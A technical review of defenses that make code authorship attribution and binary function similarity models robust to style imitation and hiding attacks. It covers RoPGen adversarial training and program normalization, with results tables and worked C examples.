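# Defenses that make code authorship and binary similarity models robust to imitation

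## How the models recognise authors and functions, and how imitation misleads them

Code authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a program from its coding style, meaning the author's habits in layout, names, syntax and choice of constructs. Binary function similarity is the task of estimating whether two functions do the same thing by comparing their compiled code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Researchers now mostly use machine learning for both tasks, and both kinds of model have the same weakness. Someone can rewrite a program so that it behaves exactly as before but looks like another person's work or a different function. Such a rewrite is called a semantics-preserving transformation, and a standard example is changing a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A defense is any change to a model or its input that helps the model give the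 right answer despite such rewriting.

### The two tasks

Suppose an analyst has eight signed programs by each of 250 programmers and one unsigned file. A model trained on the signed programs scores the unsigned file for every programmer, and the analyst takes the programmer with the highest score as the author. This method always produces a name, even when the real author is not among the 250. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, addressed this by discarding low-confidence answers. In a test with 30 candidate authors, a 15% confidence threshold discarded the answers for all 420 files by outsiders, along with four correct answers for the 150 files by the candidates.

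For compiled code, suppose an analyst wants to know whether a router's software contains a copy of a function with a known security flaw, taken from an old version of a library. The router's maker probably used a different compiler, perhaps for a different processor, so the bytes will differ. A similarity model scores the flawed function against each function in the router and ranks the candidates. Many models first turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar code gets nearby lists, and then search for the nearest ones. The input may be the instructions themselves or the control-flow graph, a diagram of a function's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them.

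The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a true match above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC can make a model look better than it is. Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022), in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, re-implemented ten approaches and ran them on the same data. Their best embedding model reached an AUC of 0.87 when compiler, settings and processor could all vary, but it put the true match first only 44% of the time in a search with 100 false candidates for each true one.

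Marcelli and colleagues count two functions as similar if they come from the same source code, which is narrower than doing the same thing. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on both kinds of similarity. AUC was about 5–10% lower on obfuscated code (code automatically rewritten to be hard to read or analyse while keeping its behaviour) than on ordinary recompiled programs, and typically 20–30% lower on independent solutions to the same contest problem. The models recognise common ancestry much better than common behaviour, which gives an imitator some opportunity to mislead them.

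### Who needs the defenses, and who does not want them

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had in mind investigators who trace malware, courts that settle copyright disputes, and teachers who suspect that a student handed in someone else's work. In each case, someone has a motive to forge a style. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) addresses supply chain attacks in which an intruder publishes harmful code under a trusted contributor's name. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) describes how analysts search binaries for reused copies of a vulnerable function and decide whether each copy has the patch. An analyst who misses a copy because it no longer resembles the original will leave it unfixed.

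The same attribution threatens programmers who have good reason to stay anonymous. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention an Iranian programmer who received a death sentence in 2012 for developing photo-sharing software that ended up on pornographic websites. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) raises the same concern about contributors to the anonymity networks Tor and I2P. Publishing only the compiled program does not remove the risk. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan and six co-authors, 2015) concludes that programmers who want anonymity "need to take extreme countermeasures". Rewriting that misleads a forensic examiner protects these programmers, so a better defense against it would make them easier to identify.

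### Style in ten lines of C

Here is a function that adds up the positive numbers in a list:

```c
// add up the positive entries
int sum_positive(int *v, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (v[i] > 0) {
            total += v[i];
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

Another programmer might write this instead, with identical results:

```c
int sumPos(int *a, int len)
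{
  int s = 0, k = 0;
  while (k < len) {
    s += a[k] > 0 ? a[k] : 0;
    k++;
  }
  return s;
}
```

Layout features describe how the code looks. The first author indents by four spaces, puts the function's opening brace on the same line as its header and includes a comment, while the second indents by two spaces and puts the brace on its own line. Lexical features come from the words and symbols in the code. For example, `int` occurs five times in one version and four in the other, and one author separates words in names with underscores while the other uses capital letters.

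Syntactic features require a parser, which turns the code into an abstract syntax tree. Each construct is a node, with its parts below it. In the first version, an `if` node sits inside a `for` node. The second has a `while` node and uses a conditional operator (the `?` and `:`) instead of an `if`. A model can count how often each kind of node occurs, how deep the nesting goes, and which nodes sit directly below which others. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that pairs of adjacent nodes told authors apart better than any other feature. On 62 programmers with nine files each, syntactic features alone gave 96.1% accuracy, and all the other features together gave 88.9%.

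Layout provides almost no evidence of authorship when programmers are trying to hide their identity. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) trained a model on layout features only. It identified 27.5% of 204 programmers, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had tidied the test files. Work on defenses therefore concentrates on words and syntax.

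### Three models and one dataset

Three authorship models come up again and again in this literature. The oldest is the random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. For 250 authors it starts with some 120,000 features per file and keeps only those that carry information about the author. The test is information gain,

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M),

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the drop in uncertainty about the author A once the value of feature M is known. Of the 928 most important features 44% were syntactic, 1% concerned layout and the rest were lexical. The classifier is a set of 300 decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the files, and its answer is the author that most trees pick. It was right for 95% of files when 250 programmers had all solved the same nine problems, and for about 93% with 1,600 programmers.

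In 2018 Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues, in *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification*, dropped the syntax tree. Their system, DL-CAIS, works only with terms of one to three words. Each term t in a file d gets the weight

TF(t, d) × (log(|D| / DF(t)) + 1),

where TF is the term's frequency in the file, |D| the number of files and DF(t) the number of files that contain the term. Common terms thus count for less. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, condenses the weights into a shorter list of numbers, and a random forest picks the author from that. DL-CAIS reached 96% accuracy on 1,600 authors and 92.3% on 8,903. Because it needs no parser, it works for several programming languages without redesign. Abuhamad and colleagues also argued that a programmer could not escape it merely by renaming variables, since the most telling terms were mostly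 keywords of the language.

PbNN, from *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2020), breaks a file into triples, each made of two tokens at the leaves of the syntax tree and the path between them. In the ten-line function above, one triple joins `v` to `0` by going up from `v` through the array access to the comparison, then down to `0`. A neural network combines a file's triples into one vector and outputs a probability for each author. It needs many examples per author. Accuracy was 97.9% on 40 Java authors, most of whom had many files, but 79.3% on 1,600 C++ authors with nine files each.

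To compare models fairly, researchers need code in which the task does not reveal the author. If Alice writes a project's network code and Bob writes its user interface, a model may label every file correctly by recognising the task instead of the author's style. Google Code Jam, a yearly programming contest, avoids this because everyone solves the same problems. Quiring and colleagues took 204 authors from the 2017 contest who had all solved the same 8 tasks, for a total of 1,632 C++ files averaging 74 lines. They ran every file through a formatter, then trained on seven tasks and tested on the eighth, repeating the split until each task had served as the test. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test programs that a model labels correctly, was 90.4% for the random forest and 88.4% for their version of DL-CAIS.

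It is doubtful how well such figures hold outside contests. A contest file has one author, no house style and no colleague who asks for changes. Bogomolov and colleagues built more realistic data from software projects, where developers' habits change over time and between projects. Even without an attack, a model that distinguished 40 authors with 98% accuracy in one setting reached only 22% on 21 developers in another.

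### Imitation, hiding and how to count them

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which proposes training on imitated code as a defense, defines two attacks. Let M be the model, p a program by author s that M labels correctly, and p′ a rewritten version that does the same thing. In an imitation attack, the attacker picks another author t in advance and succeeds if M(p′) = t. In a hiding attack, the attacker succeeds if M(p′) ≠ s. Any successful imitation also counts as successful hiding, so hiding is the easier goal.

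An attacker can also hide a compiled function by rewriting it until the model no longer links it to the original. The attacker can imitate by making the model match the function to a chosen one, as *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) does.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs on which the attack reaches its goal, and the denominator matters. Li and colleagues count hiding attacks against the programs that the model had labelled correctly beforehand, and imitation attacks against all test programs. Robust accuracy is the share of test programs still labelled correctly after the attack. Take 1,000 test programs and a clean accuracy of 90%, so that 900 labels are right. A hiding attack with a success rate of 60% on those 900 spoils 540 and leaves 360. If the 100 original mistakes stay mistakes, robust accuracy is 36%:

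robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − hiding success rate).

No such formula exists for imitation. If the model attributes 20% of all 1,000 programs to the chosen author, at most 800 can still be labelled correctly, and fewer will be if it attributes some of those to a third person. An imitation rate therefore sets only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A low rate can make a model look safe even when it attributes programs to other wrong authors.

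### The attack of 2019

Simko and colleagues showed that people can imitate a programmer's style by hand well enough to mislead the random forest. Quiring and colleagues later automated this imitation, and their attack became the standard test for defenses of source-code authorship models.

The attack by Quiring and colleagues combines 36 automatic rewrites. Some change control flow or declarations, while others swap one library call for an equivalent one or bring in variable names and type definitions that the target author favours. Choosing among them is difficult because one small edit shifts many features at once, and there is no general way to work backwards from a desired set of features to a program that has them. Quiring and colleagues therefore treated the problem as a game and used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search tries chains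 of rewrites, queries the model for its scores, and puts more effort into the chains that scored well. The attacker needs the model's scores, but not its training data, features or learning algorithm. Quiring and colleagues also required the result to stay readable, ruled out junk code, and left layout unchanged.

Hiding succeeded on 99.2% of correctly labelled files against the random forest and on 99.1% against DL-CAIS. By the formula above, robust accuracy falls below 1% for both. The imitation test covered the files for all eight tasks across the 380 ordered pairs of 20 randomly drawn authors. With two sample files by the target author, imitation succeeded in 77.3% of cases against the random forest and 81.3% against DL-CAIS. Without samples, the rates were 71.2% and 69.1%. An attacker with no access to the real model, who practised on a stand-in trained on other files, fooled the random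 forest in 52% of cases.

Most successful imitations changed no more than ten lines. Against DL-CAIS, borrowed names, constants and type definitions made up 48% of the rewrites' contribution, which weakens the hope that keywords would protect that model from cosmetic changes. Two of the 20 authors were hard to imitate against the random forest, but most of the other authors could still imitate them on at least one task.

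Some of this evidence is weaker than the headline rates suggest, though its weaknesses don't make the models look any better. Quiring and colleagues ran each program on the contest's test input to check that its behaviour had not changed, and they admit that some replacements differ in corner cases, such as a fixed-size array in place of a string of any length. To check plausibility, they asked 15 people to tell original files from modified ones, and the participants were right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

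Li and colleagues later ran the search attack on the same 204-author data, allowing at most three rewrites per program to preserve most of the original style. They compared it with their own attack, which checks 23 style attributes of a program against the target author's habits and rewrites whatever differs, without querying the model. The table gives percentages for models with no defense. The 2019 imitation figures are those with sample files.

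| Attack | Model | Clean accuracy | Hiding success | Imitation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2019 | Random forest | 90.4 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| Search, 2019 | DL-CAIS | 88.4 | 99.1 | 81.3 |
| Search, at most three rewrites | DL-CAIS | 88.2 | 87.7 | 22.2 |
| Search, at most three rewrites | PbNN | 84.8 | 81.3 | 9.7 |
| Style copying | DL-CAIS | 88.2 | 94.8 | 43.9 |
| Style copying | PbNN | 84.8 | 95.0 | 36.8 |

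The drop in the success rate of imitation attacks on DL-CAIS, from 81.3% to 22.2%, is largely due to the limit of three rewrites. The rate was 5.8% with one rewrite allowed and 38.8% with five. Success against an attacker limited to three rewrites therefore shows only that a defense can withstand a fairly weak attack. Style copying is also much faster than the search, taking about 1.5 seconds per program instead of 2,417.

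Language models can also rewrite programs. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models by then, to disguise code from a random forest, and found it hard to keep the rewritten programs working.

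## Training authorship models on imitated styles

Li and colleagues devised a style-copying attack that takes seconds and needs no access to the model under attack, so a defender can run it too. In RoPGen (Robust coding style Patterns Generation), the defender uses this attack to rewrite the training programs in other authors' styles, then trains the model on the results under the names of their real authors. Training on attacked examples with their correct labels is called adversarial training. Across two models and four datasets, RoPGen cut the success rate of imitation attacks by 22.8 percentage points on average, and that of hiding attacks by 41.0 points. Most of the reduction was against the same attack that had generated the training examples.

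### The 23 style attributes

The attack and the defense use the same list of style attributes, which Li and colleagues collected from earlier papers that had each used a few. They dropped layout because any formatting tool can change it. They also dropped attributes that software cannot change automatically without altering what the program does, and attribute values so awkward that programmers rarely use them. All 23 remaining attributes apply to C++, 20 to C and 13 to Java.

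| Level | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Words and symbols (5) | naming method (`myCount` or `my_count`); names of temporary variables; names of other local variables and functions; global constants; array access as `arr[i]` or `*(arr+i)` |
| Statements (14) | place of variable definitions; initialization with the definition or later; one or several variables per definition; form of assignments; form of increments; user-defined types; macros; included files; explicit `return 0`; use of `namespace std`; synchronization of C and C++ streams; redirection of streams to files; C or C++ library calls; fixed or dynamic memory |
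| Blocks (3) | `for` or `while`; `if`, `switch` or conditional operator; joint conditions or nested `if` statements |
| Functions (1) | depth of nesting or number of lines |

Sixteen of these have only a few possible values. A loop, for instance, is either a `for` or a `while`. The other seven, such as variable names, macros and included files, are open-ended, so no training set can cover every value.

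To imitate a target author, the rewriting program first builds a profile from the author's sample files, averaging the numerical attributes and listing the values of the others by frequency. It then changes every attribute of the source program that conflicts with the profile, either because the value never occurs there or because a number differs from the average by more than a set threshold. In Li and colleagues' example, nine attributes apply to a short C++ program and four conflict with the profile: temporary variable names, library calls, loop type and nesting depth. The rewriting program reduces the nesting by moving part of `main` into a new function.

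An attacker who only wants to hide their authorship also imitates another author. The attack program counts how many lines would change in an imitation of each other author, then picks the author who requires the most changes. This method hid 94.8% of the correctly labelled Code Jam C++ files from DL-CAIS, while changing each attribute to a random value hid only 77.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to habits that no automatic rewrite can change, so a program with a randomized style may still resemble its real author more than anyone else.

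### Other people's styles under the true author's name

Step 1 of the defense runs this imitation on the training set. Suppose that Alice wrote the first of the two list-summing functions shown earlier, and Bob the second. Alice's function in Bob's style might look like this:

```c
// add up the positive entries
int sumPos(int *a, int len) {
    int s = 0, k = 0;
    while (k < len) {
        s += a[k] > 0 ? a[k] : 0;
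        k++;
    }
    return s;
}
```

The names, declarations, loop and conditional are now Bob's, while the comment, indentation and brace are still Alice's. RoPGen adds the program to the training set with the label "Alice".

Step 1 can reduce the information gain, defined earlier for the random forest, of the attributes it rewrites. Suppose Alice and Bob have equally many files, so the uncertainty about the author is one bit. If Alice always writes `for` and Bob always writes `while`, the loop type removes all the uncertainty, and its information gain is one bit. After Step 1, each of them has as many `for` files as `while` files, so the loop type's information gain is zero. With 204 authors, each program appears once in its original style and once in each of the 203 others. If every rewrite succeeded completely, every author's files would have the same mix of the 23 attributes, and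 the model could tell authors apart only by what the rewriting doesn't change, such as how they break a problem into steps.

In the example, Alice's rewritten function is identical to Bob's own except for layout and the comment, but the two have different labels. A model that ignores those differences cannot label both correctly. A 74-line contest file contains more evidence of its author than a ten-line function, but people who solve the same task often write similar code. Step 1 may therefore remove some genuine evidence of authorship along with the evidence that is easy to forge.

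The rewrites never change layout, so for a model that uses layout, it would be the most reliable evidence left after Step 1. An attacker could then erase that evidence with a formatting tool. DL-CAIS and PbNN do not use layout, so this problem does not affect them. For a model that does, the defender would have to run a formatter over every file first.

Step 1 also produces a very large number of programs. With m training files by each of δ authors, it adds

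m × δ × (δ − 1)

programs. For the 204 Code Jam C++ authors, with seven training files each, that makes 289,884 programs on top of the 1,428 originals. RoPGen allows the defender to protect only some of the authors. For 20 authors, 140 files in 203 styles each make 28,420 new programs. The total grows with the square of the number of authors, so 1,600 authors with nine files each would need about 23 million. Even one newcomer to the group of 204 would add 2,856 programs, because the newcomer has to imitate everyone else and everyone else has to imitate the newcomer.

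For PbNN on the Code Jam C++ data, Li and colleagues report that training time rose from 65.5 to 5,876 seconds, roughly ninetyfold. They consider this practical because a defender rarely retrains a model and the time to label a test program barely changed (0.010 seconds before, 0.012 after). But the reported training time looks low. At the 1.5 seconds they give for one imitation, 5,876 seconds would yield fewer than 4,000 programs if they were made one at a time. The 28,420 programs for 20 authors would take almost 12 hours, and the full set about five days. Either the reported time leaves out most of the rewriting, or the rewriting was done on fewer programs or on many at once.

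### Small changes and sub-networks

Step 2 makes a separate set of programs whose style differs only slightly from the original. A defender who has examples that already fool the model, for instance from the 2019 search attack, applies the sequence of rewrites that produced each example to every training program. One hundred examples and 1,428 training files would give 142,800 programs. The search took an average of 2,417 seconds per program, so generating the hundred examples would take nearly three days of computing. A defender without such examples changes one attribute at a time, for instance by switching a `while` to a `for` or using a random author's variable names. Doing this for all 23 attributes gives 23 × 1,428 = 32,844 programs.

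Step 3 trains the neural network on both sets. The original and imitated programs go through the whole network, which has weights θ. For a program u by author v, the loss is

L_std = l(N(θ, u), v),

where N is the network's prediction and l is a standard measure of error such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true author. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

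The slightly changed programs go through smaller networks cut out of the large one. Each sub-network j keeps only the first part of the nodes in every layer, a share w_j between a lower limit and 1. For DL-CAIS on the Code Jam C++ data, Li and colleagues used three sub-networks and a lower limit of 0.8. For a changed program u′ by author v′, the losses of the n sub-networks add up to

L_subnet = l(N(θ_w1, u′), v′) + … + l(N(θ_wn, u′), v′),

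and the training minimizes the sum L_std + L_subnet.

The sub-networks share the whole network's weights. In a layer of 100 nodes with sub-networks of widths 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95, the first 80 nodes contribute to all four predictions, and the last five contribute only to the whole network's prediction. The first 80 must therefore learn to identify the author without the other 20, on programs with small changes of style. The remaining nodes can then capture further evidence.

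The idea comes from image recognition, where Yang, Zhu and Chen (2020), in *GradAug*, called it gradient augmentation. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training uses it to decide which way to move the weights. Adding L_subnet to the loss adds a second term to the gradient, hence the name. Older methods such as dropout, which disconnects random parts of the network during training, also disturb the gradient, but with random noise. Yang and colleagues argue that their disturbance is more useful because it comes from parts of the network that are learning the same task. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *GradAug* raised the accuracy of a standard network from 76.32% to 78.79%. The best rival method in the same comparison reached 78.60%.

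RoPGen changes GradAug's training method in two ways. It trains the whole network on imitated programs as well as the originals, whereas GradAug trains it only on the original images. It also trains the sub-networks to predict the true author rather than to match the whole network's output.

### Results for eight models

Li and colleagues trained DL-CAIS and PbNN with and without RoPGen on four datasets. One contains the 1,632 Code Jam C++ files that Quiring and colleagues had used. Another contest dataset has 2,396 Java files by 74 authors. The other two are from GitHub. One has 2,827 Java files by 40 authors, and the other has 2,072 C files by 67 authors, with comments and near-duplicates removed.

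The imitation attacks used 20 authors drawn at random from each dataset and rewrote each author's programs in the style of each of the other 19. For each target, they used two files from outside the training and test data as samples of the style. The hiding attacks used the same 20 authors. The search attack handles only C and C++, so it was run on two datasets, with at most three rewrites per program. The table shows percentages, with the denominators given earlier. The number before each arrow is for the ordinary model, and the number after it is for the model trained with RoPGen.

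| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Imitation by style copying | Hiding by style copying | Imitation by search | Hiding by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-CAIS, Code Jam C++ | 88.2 → 92.1 | 43.9 → 3.4 | 94.8 → 15.0 | 22.2 → 19.4 | 87.7 → 58.3 |
| DL-CAIS, GitHub C | 79.9 → 84.9 | 24.3 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 12.4 | 18.2 → 3.7 | 15.7 → 9.0 |
| DL-CAIS, Code Jam Java | 98.5 → 98.5 | 17.7 → 0.7 | 66.3 → 10.9 | – | – |
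| DL-CAIS, GitHub Java | 88.4 → 90.0 | 45.1 → 0.3 | 45.0 → 4.2 | – | – |
| PbNN, Code Jam C++ | 84.8 → 67.6 | 36.8 → 6.3 | 95.0 → 35.0 | 9.7 → 5.1 | 81.3 → 60.0 |
| PbNN, GitHub C | 76.7 → 79.7 | 18.4 → 7.2 | 42.7 → 11.6 | 9.4 → 1.8 | 53.7 → 23.5 |
| PbNN, Code Jam Java | 86.2 → 83.6 | 21.0 → 0.6 | 60.3 → 25.0 | – | – |
| PbNN, GitHub Java | 95.4 → 86.1 | 74.6 → 18.0 | 64.5 → 25.7 | – | – |

RoPGen's average reductions, 22.8 points for imitation and 41.0 for hiding, combine eight results for style copying with four for the search. Against style copying, imitation fell by 30.5 points on average and hiding by 50.5. Against the search, they fell by 7.4 and 21.9 points. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, summarises RoPGen by the combined averages, which describe neither group well.

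Robust accuracy better reflects what an analyst would gain. For DL-CAIS on the Code Jam C++ data, the formula from the previous section gives about 78% under style copying, up from 5%, and about 38% under the search with three rewrites, up from 11%. These figures are approximate because the clean accuracy covers all 204 authors and the attacks cover only 20. Still, an attacker who can query the model and is willing to wait defeats the defended model more than half the time.

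RoPGen gave almost no protection against imitation by search on this dataset. The success rate fell from 5.8% to 5.7% with one rewrite allowed, from 22.2% to 19.4% with three, and from 38.8% to 37.7% with five. Hiding became harder at every setting, but with five rewrites it still worked on 66.6% of files, down from 90.5%. Li and colleagues tested no more than five rewrites. The original search had no such limit and reached 81.3% against the undefended DL-CAIS, and these results give no reason to expect that RoPGen would lower that figure much.

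Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average for DL-CAIS and fell by 6.5 for PbNN, whose largest loss by far, 17.2 points, was on the Code Jam C++ data. That dataset has the most authors and the fewest files per author, and Bogomolov and colleagues had already found that PbNN needs many examples per author. Conflicting labels of the kind shown above probably matter most there too, since everyone solves the same tasks. PbNN may also be more sensitive to the rewrites. On the contest Java files, changes to naming, declarations, imports and function size moved its predictions to the target author more often than those of DL-CAIS, which Li and colleagues attribute to PbNN's reliance on paths through the syntax tree.

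### Which step does the work

Li and colleagues removed parts of RoPGen one at a time and measured DL-CAIS on the Code Jam C++ data again. They also compared it with three simpler kinds of adversarial training on the same model. One adds examples from the search attack to the training set, and another adds both those examples and the imitated programs. The third, PGD-AT, is a standard defense for image classifiers. At each training step it looks for the worst allowed change to the input, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that changed input:

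minimize over θ the sum, over training programs p, of max l(N(θ, p′), v), where p′ ranges over the allowed changes to p.

The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Imitation by style copying | Hiding by style copying | Imitation by search | Hiding by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 43.9 | 94.8 | 22.2 | 87.7 |
| RoPGen, all steps | 3.4 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 58.3 |
| Step 1 only | 3.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 80.6 |
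| Steps 1 and 2, no sub-networks | 3.8 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 62.7 |
| Steps 2 and 3, no imitated programs | 25.0 | 65.0 | 27.0 | 61.3 |
| Search examples added | 45.7 | 100.0 | 20.4 | 61.4 |
| Search examples and imitated programs added | 5.1 | 15.8 | 25.4 | 63.5 |
| PGD-AT | 24.2 | 94.2 | 20.6 | 81.7 |

Step 1 alone produces nearly all of the gain against style copying. The slight changes of Step 2 help against hiding by search, lowering its success rate from 80.6% to 62.7%. Sub-networks contribute little on this dataset. They lower that rate by another 4.4 points, which could easily be chance because it amounts to about seven files out of at most 160 (20 authors with eight files each).

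PGD-AT is a weak baseline in this comparison. On images, it can search through tiny changes to every pixel, but code has no equivalent of such changes. Code also has so many possible combinations of rewrites that Li and colleagues let PGD-AT change only one style attribute per program. The resulting model was not trained against attacks that change many attributes at once, and attacks that hid authorship by copying another author's style still succeeded on 94.2% of files.

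Simply adding the search examples and the imitated programs to the training set is a stronger baseline. On the Code Jam C++ data, it came within two percentage points of RoPGen against style copying, though its clean accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 92.1% for RoPGen. RoPGen's more elaborate training helped more on the GitHub C files, where style copying hid who wrote 12.4% of files, compared with 27.9% after the simpler training. Clean accuracy on those files was 84.9% for RoPGen and 78.2% for the simpler training.

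The model trained only on search examples had the highest clean accuracy of all on the Code Jam C++ data, 92.6%, but hiding authorship by style copying still succeeded on every file. Extra training programs can evidently help DL-CAIS label ordinary files, whether or not they make it harder to fool. RoPGen's higher clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model has learned deeper features of an author's style that can't be imitated.

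### Rewriting that the training never included

In the same table, training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. Step 1, which trains on style copying, cut the success rate of style copying by 40.7 points for imitation and 79.0 points for hiding. Against the search attack, it cut the success rate of hiding by only 7.1 points, and imitation succeeded 3.5 points more often than with no defense. Training on search examples gave no protection against style copying. Steps 2 and 3 together protected better against an attack they were not trained on. Without using any imitated programs, they lowered the success rate of hiding by style copying from 94.8% to 65.0%, though the attack still worked on most files.

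In the main results, the attacker uses the same 23 attributes, rewriting tool and procedure as the defender. The attacker's sample files and test programs are new to the model, so the results show that it has learned more than the particular training files. They give little evidence about how it would handle an attacker who changes something outside the list, such as the order of functions in a file or the way numbers are written. Li and colleagues also did not test rewriting by hand, which they left to future work because it requires approval from an ethics board and depends on the skill of the programmers. A more demanding test that would take little extra work is to leave some of the 23 attributes out of the training and let the attacker use them.

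Language models, which Pordanesh and Tan used to disguise code, can produce such unfamiliar rewrites. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) used GPT-4o to attack PbNN and several pretrained models, with 28 prompts that were each for one kind of rewrite. None of the attacked models was trained with RoPGen. Removing comments, deleting unused code and adding statements that print the values of variables were among the most effective rewrites, and none of these is one of the 23 attributes.

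Dipongkor and colleagues left RoPGen out because they considered it too tied to particular programming languages, but they repeated part of the underlying experiment. They retrained the undefended PbNN on slightly smaller versions of three of the datasets and found that its accuracy was still rising after the usual ten passes through the training data. With up to 40 passes, it reached 94% on the contest Java files, where Li and colleagues had reported 86.2%. On the GitHub files, the two studies agree to within two points. The contest result suggests that the defense may reduce accuracy more than it first appeared to. RoPGen's 83.6% on those files is 2.6 points below the original baseline but about ten points below the better-trained one, though longer training might also improve the defended model.

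*Enhancing Robustness of Code Authorship Attribution through Expert Feature Knowledge* (Guo, Fu et al., 2024) attributes the weakness of authorship models to bias in the datasets, and tries to correct it by using expert knowledge to control which features a set of small, shallow networks extracts. Imitation attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time on average, compared with 37.8% for mainstream methods, and hiding attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 46.7%. Clean accuracy was comparable. The paper states that no existing method handles such attacks effectively, although RoPGen had appeared two years earlier. Its 23.4-point reduction in imitation success is close to RoPGen's 22.8, but the two studies have different baselines, so these averages cannot show which defense is stronger.

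## Rewriting code into a standard form before analysis

Normalization rewrites every program into a standard form before the model sees it, whereas RoPGen trains the model on many versions of each file so that it learns to ignore the differences. If every loop becomes a `while` loop, an imitator gains nothing by swapping `for` and `while`. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) introduces a defense based on this idea, called normalize-and-predict. Under the 2019 search attack, the two defended models still labelled 70.2% and 71.5% of files correctly, compared with less than 1% for the undefended versions. When the attacker knew about the normalization, the figures fell to 37.3% and 49.9%.

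The defender first writes a normalizer, a program that takes a source file p and returns its standard form, norm(p). Training then minimizes the loss on the standard forms,

sum over training programs p of l(M(norm(p)), v),

where M is the model, v the true author and l the measure of error. To attribute an unsigned file, the defender normalizes it as well and takes M(norm(p)) as the answer. Nothing else about the model changes, so the method also works for the random forest. Standard adversarial training does not, because it needs gradients and decision trees have none. Network security engineers have used the same trick since the early 2000s, cleaning up ambiguous traffic before an intrusion detector inspects it.

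### The graph of programs

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with a list of rewrites who can apply them in any order, any number of times. A model is robust on a program if it gives the same label to that program and to every version the attacker can produce from it. Robust accuracy here is the share of files on which the model is both robust and correct. This standard is stricter than resisting one particular attack because it also covers versions that no search has found.

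To see what robustness requires, draw a point for every possible program and an arrow from one program to another wherever a single rewrite turns the first into the second. Here is a small part of such a graph, for programs that print a list. The attacker can swap loop types and can swap the C function `printf` for its C++ counterpart `cout`:

```
for + printf  <-->  while + printf       recursion + printf
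     ^                    ^                      ^
     |                    |                      |
     v                    v                      v
for + cout    <-->  while + cout         recursion + cout
```

The four programs on the left form one connected component, meaning that a path joins any two of them and no path leads outside the group. The two recursive programs form another, because none of this attacker's rewrites turns a loop into recursion. Paths may follow arrows backward, which matters only for rewrites that work in one direction.

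A model is robust everywhere exactly when it gives all programs in the same component the same label. Rewrites never lead out of a component, so if all its programs share a label, no chain of rewrites can change the label. If two programs in a component have different labels, then some pair of neighbours on a path between them also has different labels. A rewrite turns one of those neighbours into the other, so the model is not robust at the program where that rewrite starts.

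A normalizer should therefore pick one program from each component, such as the version with `while` and `cout`, and return that program for every member of the component. The model then receives the same input whichever version the attacker submits.

### What each rewrite costs

Robustness alone is easy to get. A normalizer that turned every file into the same blank page would make any model perfectly robust and perfectly useless. What the defender wants to know is how accurate a robust model can be, and the graph gives an upper limit:

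Acc* = sum over components C of [ max over authors a of ( sum over p in C of μ(p) × Pr(a | p) ) ].

Here μ(p) is the share of all files that are exactly p, and Pr(a | p) is the probability that author a wrote a file with that text. For each component, the best robust model names the author who wrote the largest share of the files in it. (The printed definition of the probability has ≠ where the formula needs =, though the wording beside it is correct.)

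Suppose that 30% of all files are one short program with a `for` loop, all by Alice, and 20% are the same program with a `while` loop, all by Bob. The remaining files are unrelated to these, and the model labels them correctly. Without an attacker, a model that uses the loop to tell Alice from Bob can label every file correctly. If an attacker can swap the loops, that model mislabels all of Alice's and Bob's files, and its robust accuracy is 50%. A model that labels both versions as Alice's mislabels only Bob's files, so its accuracy is 80% with or without an attack. Its clean accuracy is 20 points lower because it ignores the loop.

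The same reasoning shows that a longer list of rewrites can never raise Acc*. A new rewrite either connects two programs already in the same component, which changes nothing, or merges two components. Let s₁(a) and s₂(a) be the shares of files that author a wrote in each component. Before the merger, the two components contribute max s₁(a) + max s₂(a). Afterwards they contribute max (s₁(a) + s₂(a)), which is no larger because no author's total can exceed the sum of the two maxima. The merger leaves Acc* unchanged only if the same author has the largest share in both components.

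Normalization can lose more accuracy than necessary when some rewrites work in only one direction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker can turn a rare program x into z₁ or z₂ but cannot change either one back. The three programs have different authors, and x makes up 2% of files while z₁ and z₂ make up 49% each. Normalization gives all three the same label because they belong to one component, so it is right on at most 49% of files. A model that labelled z₁ and z₂ separately would be right on 98% even under attack, because the attacker cannot alter those files.

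### The FastNorm loop

Finding a file's exact standard form would mean listing every version that the rewrites can produce, and a file with 20 independent choices between two constructs already has about a million. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote FastNorm, which approximates the standard form by applying rewrites from its own list until none of them would change the file.

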